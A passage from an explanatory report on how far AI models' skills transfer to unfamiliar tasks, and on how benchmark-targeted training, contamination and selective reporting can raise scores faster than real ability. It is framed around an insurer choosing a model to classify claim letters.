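| ν | Diversity of the training tasks, meaning how well they cover what a new task might need |

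The first part of the formula is the error from an imperfect representation. This error shrinks as training data grows, but low diversity among the training tasks multiplies it. The second part is the error from having few examples of the new task.

Suppose the representation turns a claim letter into two numbers. The first measures how much water damage the letter describes, and the second measures how clearly it states that the water came from outside the policyholder's flat. A task is then a pair of weights on these numbers. A task with weights (1, 0) depends only on the amount of damage, and one with weights (0, 1) depends only on where the water came from.

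When the rules are weights like these, ν is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA/t, where A is a table with one row of weights per training task. In the two cases below, that eigenvalue is the smaller of the two average squared weights.

| Training tasks | Average squared first weight | Average squared second weight | Smallest eigenvalue | 1/eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at (1, 0.1), half at (1, −0.1) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |
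| Half at (1, 0), half at (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The first part of the error bound is 50 times as large for the narrow set of tasks. Since it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, a developer would need 2,500 times as many examples of each task to make up for the lack of spread. Adding more tasks of the same sort would not raise ν. The location of the leak barely affects the answers in the narrow set, so a learner can get it completely wrong with almost no increase in training error. A new task at (0, 1) depends only on that location. If every training task lay exactly at (1, 0), ν would be zero, and no amount of training data would help.

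When the training tasks are diverse, a new task needs far fewer examples. Tripuraneni and colleagues, for example, analyze yes-or-no classification in which each input has d numbers and the representation reduces them to r. With enough training data, the error bound for a new task with m examples falls from about √(d/m) to about √(r/m). If d is 1,000 and r is 2, the new task needs 1/500 as many examples for the same guarantee.

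The formula gives an upper limit for the least favourable new task, so a model might still do well on a task at (1, 0.05) after narrow training. The proof also assumes that the inputs of all tasks come from the same source, which is untrue of web pages and claim letters, and nobody can calculate ν for a commercial model. But the formula explains how a model can have had an enormous amount of training and still lack the one distinction that a particular job depends on.

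By the early 2020s, developers had begun training language models on a variety of tasks. In 2021, Google's FLAN project rewrote dozens of existing datasets as instructions, trained a model on them, and tested it on types of tasks excluded from training. Super-NaturalInstructions extended the approach to more than 1,600 tasks in 2022. Raventós and colleagues say such collections were expensive to make and therefore covered only a few domains.

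### Training in simulated workplaces

RL environments are a newer way to add variety. Surge AI builds them, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they teach general skills. It trained the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on office tasks in 27 categories. The tasks involved spreadsheets, calendars, search and file systems, and usually took 25 to 40 or more steps. The original model failed too often to learn from its own attempts, so Surge trained it on worked examples before using reinforcement learning.

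*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the same company, reports training another open model, GLM 4.6, with reinforcement learning alone. The training environment simulates the customer-support desk of a fictional computer-parts retailer, with 23 software tools and over 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. The researchers trained the model on 1,000 tasks and kept back 150 for testing.

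Both studies also used three outside benchmarks. Toolathlon has 108 long tasks across 32 applications, τ²-Bench simulates customer-service conversations, and BFCL checks whether a model calls software functions correctly.

| Test | Gain after office tasks | Gain after customer-support tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the training environment | 17.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Toolathlon | 9.6 | 6.8 |
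| τ²-Bench | 5.3 | 7.4 (retail part) |
| BFCL | 3.5 (version 4) | 4.5 (parallel calls), 2.0 (simple calls) |

In both studies the gains were largest on the held-out tasks. Among the outside benchmarks, the office tasks helped most with Toolathlon, and the customer-support tasks helped most with customer service. Surge AI named its office collection *Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon*, so it presumably meant the collection to resemble that benchmark, although it says the training set included none of the benchmark's tasks.

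Gains in percentage points are a rough measure of transfer, because a model that already scores well has little room to improve. GLM 4.6 went from 91.0% to 95.5% on parallel function calls, which halved its errors. It gained more points on Toolathlon, going from 18.8% to 25.6%, but this removed only about 8% of its errors there. The order of the benchmarks in the table is therefore not a precise ranking of how similar they are to the training tasks.

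The changes in the models' behaviour are perhaps better evidence that they learned general skills that carried over to unfamiliar tasks, since finishing a job and doing it reliably are useful in almost any office. In one held-out task, a model had to compare four library reports with a catalogue and write a list of corrections. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model collected the right information but never wrote the file. Afterwards, it wrote the file and checked it. The GLM model became more consistent, passing 17.6% of Toolathlon tasks on all three attempts, up from 9.3%.

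Mehta and colleagues believe that the realism of their environment and its expert-written scoring criteria contributed to the transfer. They did not train on a simplified version for comparison, and there is some evidence against the role of realism. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for post-training an open model, included a stage of training on about 2,000 tasks from synthetic environments. This raised the model's score by 9.8 points on the retail part of τ²-Bench and by 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas, another test of tool use. The starting models differ, so the results don't show that synthetic environments are better, but realism doesn't appear to be necessary for gains of this size.

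### Transfer between less similar environments

The benchmarks in these studies all have a model call software tools to complete a request. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) chose five environments with less in common: a shopping site (WebShop), a search engine for answering questions (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately in each environment and tested it in all five. The table shows the change in its score, in points.

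| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The model gained 41 points on average in the environment where it trained and 3.4 in the others. Most of the transfer was positive, and some was substantial. Training on SearchQA helped with shopping because the model learned to search for the key details of a request instead of pasting the whole request into the search box, as the original model tended to do.

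Xi and colleagues give a similarly specific cause for the 18-point loss in WebShop after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and they concluded that the model had come to depend on the list. In WebShop, which provides no such list, the model often failed to choose a valid action.

Training in a second environment could improve or worsen performance in a third, depending on the environments chosen. A model trained in WebShop and then in any one of SearchQA, ALFWorld or BabyAI gained between 10 and 16 points in TextCraft, compared with 7 from WebShop alone. But a model trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, and further training in BabyAI lowered this to 23.0. A model trained on a mix of all five environments did well in each of them, which is useful to a developer who can anticipate what customers will want.

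*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when training leaves out the environment the developer cares about. An 8-billion-parameter model played ten games in a row that shared a hidden regularity. In a number-guessing series, for example, the answer might always be 137 or 793, so a player who noticed this could stop searching the whole range. The next table gives the total reward over ten games for the original model, a model trained on the three other types of game, and one trained on all four types.

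| Game | Original model | Trained on the other three games | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 |
| Secretary (accepting or rejecting candidates in turn) | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 |

Training on the other three games raised the reward on a game by 14% on average, while including the game itself roughly doubled it or better. Variety still helped, as the model trained on all four games did 19% better on average than models trained only on the game being tested. Three games may be too few to teach a method that works on a fourth, as with the transformers that had trained on too few regression tasks.

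Transfer between whole subjects appears to be even less dependable. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning, using benchmarks in mathematics, code, law, finance and medicine. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 in the others. The results varied widely between models. One coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 in other subjects, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 in both.

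To remove some of the differences between models, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each: the first on mathematics, the second on code, and the third on problems that require knowledge and judgement. Training on mathematics helped with code, presumably because both proceed by strict logical steps. Scores in law, finance and medicine fell after training on either mathematics or code. The third copy improved at mathematics but got worse at the knowledge-based benchmarks, even though it had supposedly trained on that kind of problem. Hu and colleagues suggest that such work is too varied for practice in one part of it to help with another. An open model trained on finance also did worse on legal questions and on checking statements against tables.

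This is somewhat discouraging for the insurer, whose letters require judgement about messy descriptions. If a new release has a higher headline score because of reinforcement learning in mathematics and code, these results give little reason to expect an improvement on the letters. However, most of the models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and were trained on one or two subjects. Leading developers train on many more kinds of task, and these results don't show how well that works.

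### Rules that a model has never seen

A task can also be unfamiliar because its rules are new. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to models in ordinary English and asked them to write in those languages without seeing any examples. The languages combined features that are rare or unknown in real ones, so a model that relied on familiar word patterns would often produce the wrong output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning, collecting 50 outputs from each for every rule.

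Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most models followed most of the rules to some extent. Some outputs exactly matched the answer key for a complicated translation. Zimmerman and colleagues argue that the models must have represented the meaning of the instructions, because superficial patterns in the training text would have led them to the wrong answer. They think this refutes the strong form of the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots" that can only recombine such patterns. They do not claim that the models understand language as people do, and they found that familiar patterns still strongly influenced the output. They suggest that a model may often have the knowledge it needs but lack control over which patterns it follows.

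The published results are preliminary and cover only some of the planned rules. They also show only what is possible. The parrot claim is refuted if some models follow a strange rule some of the time, but the insurer needs a model that applies 60 definitions correctly to at least 95% of letters.

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote mathematics problems so that each one replaced a familiar rule with a false one, for example by telling the model to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing. A 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones. In the example they describe, the model used the usual order of operations instead of the new one.

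Chen and colleagues conclude that the model recites what it has memorised and does not reason. This seems too strong, since the model applied the false rule correctly in two cases out of five. They also don't report how the model did on the rewritten problems before training, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause of its errors. The result is still relevant to any workplace whose definitions conflict with ordinary usage, as the insurer's do when they separate two kinds of water damage. Stronger models with step-by-step reasoning would presumably do better, as o1 did on rare versions of common tasks.

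Some rules at work are never written down, and models have had trouble noticing them. In one number-guessing series that Mittal and colleagues gave to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the answer was always one of the same three numbers, but the model still started from the middle of the range in the ninth game. Similarly, if nearly all letters from one block of flats concerned the same leaking pipe, a clerk would soon notice, but a model might not, even with the earlier letters in its prompt. In several of the study's games, models did worse when the prompt described the pattern in full, because they applied it too rigidly and broke other rules.

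### How transfer changes with distance

Most of these studies compare a few environments or subjects that clearly differ, but do not measure by how much. Chen and colleagues measured the differences between 44,785 problems from four benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in healthcare, using software that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then trained models on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster and tested them on five groups of 80 problems at increasing distances from it.

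| Distance from training problems | Gain, 3 billion parameters | Gain, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | +2.25 points | +7.25 points |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

Each group has 80 problems, so the larger model's loss in the last row is two problems, which could be chance. The steady decline in both models is more convincing than any one figure.

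When new tasks closely resemble the training tasks, performance may not drop at all. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of the larger model on a mathematics benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems, and both scored 74.0% on the test. Xi and colleagues found that training on only the easier WebShop tasks raised the score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. A good result on held-out tasks from the same source is therefore very weak evidence of transfer to a different source. Surge AI makes the same point about its own 17.3-point gain, since a model that has learned the quirks of an environment will also do well on held-out tasks that share them.

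Subject matter is only one part of the distance between tasks. Training on customer-support tasks for a computer retailer improved the overall score on Toolathlon, whose tasks include grading coursework and managing servers. Those tasks cover different subjects but, like customer support, require a model to look things up in several places, apply conditions and produce a structured result. Training in BabyAI hurt performance in WebShop partly because the two environments present the available actions differently. A measure based on the meaning of the text, like the one Chen and colleagues used, would miss this difference. No formula yet predicts transfer from distance the way the log-linear relationship predicts accuracy from the number of relevant documents.

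For the insurer, extra training on customer-service work would plausibly help more than the same amount on programming, because customer-service work also involves reading what a customer wrote and applying a company's policy. The benefit would probably be smallest for the insurer's codes that depart from ordinary usage. A new release could therefore improve on letters that the old model already handled well and still make the same mistakes on the difficult ones.

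Outsiders know too little about a commercial model's training to work out in advance how far their own task is from the tasks it was trained on. Choosing a larger model may not help either. Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same families and found that gains in the trained subjects grew faster with size than gains in other subjects.

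## How training aimed at benchmarks raises their scores

Developers see benchmark results while building a model and know that customers and journalists will see the final ones, so they have a reason to train with the tests in mind. They can choose training text that resembles the test items, or have the model practise the same type of task. Test items can also get into the training data, by accident or on purpose. Developers can test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Each of these practices can raise a score faster than it raises ability at other work, but they differ in how much the model learns, and a check that detects one can miss another.

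### Choosing training text that resembles a benchmark

Developers filter web text before pretraining, and they usually judge a filter by the benchmark scores of models trained on the remaining text. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) point out that this already steers the data towards the benchmarks, and they tested the effect of doing so directly.

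In one study, researchers ranked 10 million web documents by how similar their content was to each benchmark question, then scored each document by its best rank for any question. They trained a simple classifier to recognise high-scoring documents and used it to pick the top 10% of a collection of trillions of tokens. The questions came from the practice sets that accompany many benchmarks, not from the tests themselves. Using the test questions instead made almost no difference, so the gains in benchmark scores did not depend on leaked test questions.

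The researchers trained more than 500 models to compare filters at different scales. When they filtered text to target ten standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and language, a model needed 21% of the computing power that it needed with unfiltered text to reach the same average score, and 35% to 55% of what it needed with the best existing filters.

Models trained on text chosen to resemble one benchmark did well on that benchmark but worse on others. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on text resembling PIQA, a test of physical common sense, scored 82.6% on PIQA but only 27.0% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. When the text was chosen to resemble MMLU instead, the model scored 53.0% on MMLU and 74.1% on PIQA. Targeting all ten benchmarks avoided most of these losses, but the resulting model was still weaker outside the ten. The next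 table shows average scores after a longer training run.

| Text chosen to resemble | Score on the ten standard benchmarks | Score on 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| The 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Neither (an existing general filter) | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Someone who looked only at the standard benchmarks would choose the model in the first row, which is the weakest of the three on everything else. The differences are small, about two points, but they are enough to reverse the ranking.

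To detect this kind of targeting, a tester would have to use benchmarks that the developer did not have in mind. New questions in the style of the ten benchmarks would not reveal it, because the model really is better at such questions. The insurer's letters would work as a test because a filter aimed at exam questions might well remove badly spelled complaints about plumbing, which are closer to what the insurer needs a model to read.

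The effect may be weaker in the largest models. Mizrahi and colleagues found that small models did best when trained on the top 3% of the text, but estimated that models trained with about 1,000 times as much computing power would do best with the top 30%, which keeps more of the text's variety.

### Practising the type of task

A developer can also add practice material in the same form as a test, such as multiple-choice questions or worked arithmetic problems. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this affects comparisons between models. They collected 56 *base models*, which have had pretraining but no separate post-training, and tested them on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems in words. From late 2023, developers' reports began to mention practices such as mixing instructions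 and answers into pretraining text. The researchers therefore split the models at November 2023 and fitted the formula

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, α is how fast accuracy rises after that, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are than older models with the same computing power.

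The newer models led the older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then *fine-tuned* every model, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the two groups differed by only half a point on each benchmark, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models had improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

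The rankings of model families also changed. Before the extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models were clearly ahead of Meta's Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterward, all three families did about equally well for a given amount of computing power.

Another experiment changed the question format to separate knowledge from skill at multiple choice. Testers traditionally score two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones when tested this way. When the researchers listed the same answers under letters and asked for a letter, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU from letters to continuations removed their lead there. Newer models therefore seem to have been better at multiple choice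 without having more knowledge.

These comparisons hold computing power constant, so the newer models may still have been better overall. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems also probably taught the older models some arithmetic, not only familiarity with a test.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used much less material. They gave each model one example with its answer and trained it by reinforcement learning to solve it. They then trained the model on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding whichever answer it gave most often. This can teach a model to apply what it knows more consistently, but it can teach little new mathematics. In the published results, versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that various groups had fine-tuned for mathematics led the original by 27 points on average. After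 the original and the fine-tuned versions all received the same training, the lead almost vanished. Training on half of the questions and testing on the other half gave nearly the same scores, so the models were probably not just fitting the particular questions they trained on.

Some versions stayed ahead, notably those trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. So some fine-tuning seems to teach reasoning that equal practice can't.

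A model can also score poorly on a task it is capable of doing because the task is unfamiliar. On a benchmark that asks for diagnoses from patient records, Wang and Heckel found that base models scored poorly at first but were about as accurate as doctors after practice. Similarly, the insurer's model could understand every letter but answer with a paragraph of advice where the software expected a code. That fault would be much easier to fix than a failure to understand the letters.

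Equal practice is the right test for a team that plans to fine-tune whichever model it chooses. A team that can't train a model can still tune the prompt separately for each candidate. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) reports how this changes rankings, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Between the rankings with the default prompt and those with tuned instructions, tau was 0.11 on GSM8K and 0.40 on MMLU. When the tuned prompts also included worked examples, it was −0.11 on GSM8K and 0.80 on MMLU. The comparison covered only a handful of models, so tau changes considerably if just two of them swap places, but the model that does best with a standard prompt is not always the one that does best with a prompt tuned for it.

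### What developers spend on practice

Reinforcement learning (RL) has made practice tasks a large expense for AI labs. Barber and Denain cite a news report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Most of their interviewees put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. Exclusive use of an environment costs four to five times as much as shared use. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 new companies that sell environments. They also say that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, and that such a copy often costs about $20,000.

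Much of this material closely resembles popular benchmarks. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, takes a bug that programmers have already fixed in open-source software, gives the model the code from before the fix, and runs tests on the model's solution. Developers can build training tasks from the same source in the same way. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project that drew 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 code changes on GitHub. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. A model can thus practice on tens of thousands of tasks like those in SWE-bench without seeing any of the benchmark's own items. Barber and Denain mention that Prime Intellect, a company that hosts shared environments, has offered to pay for environments based on prominent benchmarks.

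Fixing bugs is also what many customers want from a model, and developers appear to be buying training environments for office work because businesses will pay for that work. Outsiders don't know how much of the money goes to tasks that resemble tests and how much goes to tasks that resemble customers' work, and many tasks resemble both. The spending is evidence that models now get practice on a huge scale, but it doesn't show that their scores have risen more than their ability.

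### Test items in the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies of them, in training data. It often happens by accident, because people post questions and solutions on the web. A contaminated model can score well by reproducing answers from its training data, which doesn't help with private work such as the insurer's letters.

The classic check for inflated scores is to write new problems to the same specification and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K with a new set called GSM1k. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, and in several families the drop appeared at almost every model size. Models that were more likely to generate the text of the GSM8K problems tended to drop further, as one would expect if those problems had been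 in their training data. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the worst-affected families could solve many of the new problems.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks that it had selected from SWE-bench with the help of software engineers in 2024. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task, taking up to 15 turns to draw out details that they could only have learned in training. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from some of the tasks. In one case, Gemini did so given only the task's identifier.

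The way GPT-5.2 solved the tasks also showed signs of contamination. It completed 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a setting called edit_only, which the task description did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had such a setting.

Faulty tests make this sort of memory especially useful. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved reliably, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the tests rejected correct solutions that differed from the original in some detail. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 84%. The best published score was then 80.9%, so further progress would increasingly have depended on guessing or remembering what the faulty tests required. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to any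 model's score. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Even the lower of its two counts, 200 broken tasks, leaves only 531 sound ones (72.6%), so the leading model must have passed some of the broken tasks. It did not necessarily do so from memory, since some of those tasks have tests so lax that they accept an incomplete fix, but the top scores are still hard to interpret.

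Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for strings of words from the benchmark, which misses items that have been reworded or independently reinvented. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many such items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had worked hard to remove duplicates. The researchers also trained models on rewritten items from MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to 22 points, and it also rose on items kept out of training. Accuracy on a similar benchmark of detective stories stayed about the same.

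A new set of MuSR questions might not have exposed this, since the training may also help with new questions in the same style. The study recommends a control benchmark that tests a similar ability in a different form, because a rise on the target alone suggests that the model has learned the test rather than the ability.

Some developers now check for reworded items as well. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench. The comparison checks for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This can find copied tasks, but it is not designed to rule out training on different tasks of the same type.

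### Publishing the best of several results

A score can also rise without any extra training. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with a formula under which model A beats model B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of developers test several versions of a model in private and publish the score of only the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon used this arrangement most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of head-to-head votes.

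Part of the gain from submitting several versions and keeping the best score is luck. If a developer submits ten identical models and chance in the voting gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points above the true value on average. The researchers submitted several versions of their own to the real site and found that this could bring an advantage even when the models were identical. When the versions differ, the winner may also be better at pleasing the site's voters, which is a real ability but may not help a company that wants a model to sort its letters.

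Collecting new votes for the published version would remove the effect of luck, but not any real advantage it has with the site's voters. Only a different kind of test could reveal that advantage. A developer can also exploit selection in ordinary benchmarks by running many and reporting those on which its model looks best. An outside evaluator can guard against this by fixing its list of tests before it sees any results.

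### Open-weight models on private tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) took this precaution when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. The model was about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on the ones CAISI chose. The table compares it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on some of CAISI's benchmarks.

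| Benchmark | Private | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | No | 90% | 91% | 1 point |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | No | 74% | 79% | 5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | No | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 14 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Yes | 44% | 60% | 16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Largely | 46% | 63% | 17 |

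The gaps are widest on the private tests, as one would expect if DeepSeek had trained with public benchmarks in mind. But the gap is almost as wide on the hacking challenges, which come from a university's training platform and which CAISI does not count as held out. These challenges are also hard for both models, whereas both score near the top of the scale on the science questions. The private tests may measure things that DeepSeek's model is worse at. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek's model did slightly better than Opus.

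On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the leading Chinese developers presumably focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear close behind the American ones, but it would be naive to attribute their results to this alone.

Tests that compare old and new items of the same kind are better evidence because they hold the task constant. They don't show consistently larger drops for open-weight models. *CoreEval* (2025) updated several older language datasets with recent real-world information. Scores on the new versions fell by 5.42% for closed models and 3.62% for open ones. Closed models generally started with higher scores and so had more room to fall, but one would expect open models to drop more if they relied more on contamination.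 *GIM* (2026) compared the public and private halves of one benchmark for 47 model configurations. The configurations ranked almost identically on both halves (a correlation of about 0.97), and no model did conspicuously better on the public half.

A model's scores do not seem less trustworthy just because it is small. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) deliberately contaminated models with GSM8K, then subtracted their gain on GSMPlus, a set of altered problems, from their gain on GSM8K. A large difference means the contamination helped mostly with the original problems. The difference grew with size in models that were only pretrained or were fine-tuned on worked examples, but shrank with size in models trained by reinforcement learning. A buyer considering a small open-weight model therefore has some reason to discount its public scores if its developer reports only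 a few chosen benchmarks, but not merely because the model is small or open.

### When aiming at benchmarks helps with other work

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training on a type of task as cheating. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, when runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became a standard way to prepare. Customers whose work closely resembles a benchmark's tasks benefit directly from such training. For example, training models on thousands of similar bug fixes helps a team that maintains a Python library, though maintainers may still reject code that passes the tests.

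Training aimed at many different benchmarks can also help with tasks that resemble none of them. When Mizrahi and colleagues chose training text to resemble the 39 other benchmarks, the model averaged 65.0 on the ten standard ones, which they had not targeted, compared with 63.3 for unfiltered text. Their method did at least as well as the best existing filter. In shorter training runs, targeting up to five of the 39 brought no steady improvement, but adding more did. By contrast, choosing text to resemble computer code from GitHub lowered the average on the ten from 56.0 to 52.3. These results fit the earlier evidence that a model needs varied training to get better at unfamiliar tasks.

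Training on a benchmark-like task can also teach a skill, not just a format. *How2Everything* (2026) describes training models to write step-by-step instructions and scoring them on a benchmark of the same kind. The gains depended on the models having had enough pretraining. If the models had learned only the expected layout, the amount of pretraining should have made little difference. The paper concludes that neither format nor memorised web pages can explain the gains.

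Even outright contamination can raise scores on benchmarks other than the ones trained on. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models, including one version deliberately trained on test items. That version's benchmark average caught up with those of leading models of its size but did not go far beyond them. Its scores also rose on some benchmarks that were not in the added data, by up to 17 points on a set of healthcare questions, and fell on none of those tested. But as the share of test items in the training data rose to 50%, the model's stories got worse. Another model rated them about half a point lower on each of coherence, style and originality, which the benchmarks did not measure.

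The value of a higher score to the insurer depends on which training produced it. Practice at customer support would probably help with the letters, even if the developer bought the environment to do well on AutomationBench, but remembered bug fixes would not.

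## What agreement among benchmarks implies for a single task

Benchmarks mostly agree about which models are best. A model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding and reasoning too. Benchmarks would disagree if developers trained each model only for a few chosen tests, so this agreement is the strongest argument for trusting a headline score. It makes a current model easy to tell from one two years older, but it is much less help to an insurer choosing among the current leading models.

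### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI measured the agreement with rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. It compared 17 benchmarks (15 according to its description of the method), and every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73 overall. Benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics, agreed almost as well as benchmarks in the same category, with median correlations of 0.68 and 0.79 respectively.

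Such a pattern suggests a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for one with principal component analysis. The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It gives each benchmark a weight v and computes a weighted sum for each model,

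v₁ × z₁ + v₂ × z₂ + v₃ × z₃ + …

where each z is how far the model's score on that benchmark lies above or below the average. The squared weights must add up to 1. Within that limit, the method picks the weights that make the sum vary as much as possible from model to model. The result is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

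Burnham's first component captured about half of the variance in the scores. All its weights were positive, and the 12 largest were similar, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark to 0.30 for GPQA-Diamond's science questions. A model's value on this component is therefore fairly close to its unweighted average score.

A simple case shows what "half" means. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another to the same degree ρ, the first component's share of the variance is

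(1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k

With 20 benchmarks, the share is 5% if they are uncorrelated, 52.5% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and about 74% if every pair has a correlation of 0.73. Burnham's figure therefore suggests that typical correlations in that dataset were closer to 0.5 than to 0.73. However, the two analyses are not directly comparable, because Burnham used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from the five most similar models.

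Burnham also compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. The first was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The method can only detect strengths that show up on several benchmarks at once, so this result does not establish that models differ in little besides general capability. If one model were unusually good at applying private classification schemes and only one benchmark required this, the strength would be part of the leftover variation rather than a separate component, and further tests would be needed to distinguish it from noise.

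### The "Claudiness" component

The second component has large positive weights on some benchmarks and large negative weights on others, so it separates models that are good at different things.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Tasks on a computer's desktop | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Tasks on a computer's desktop | +0.35 |
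| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Visual puzzles about physics | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

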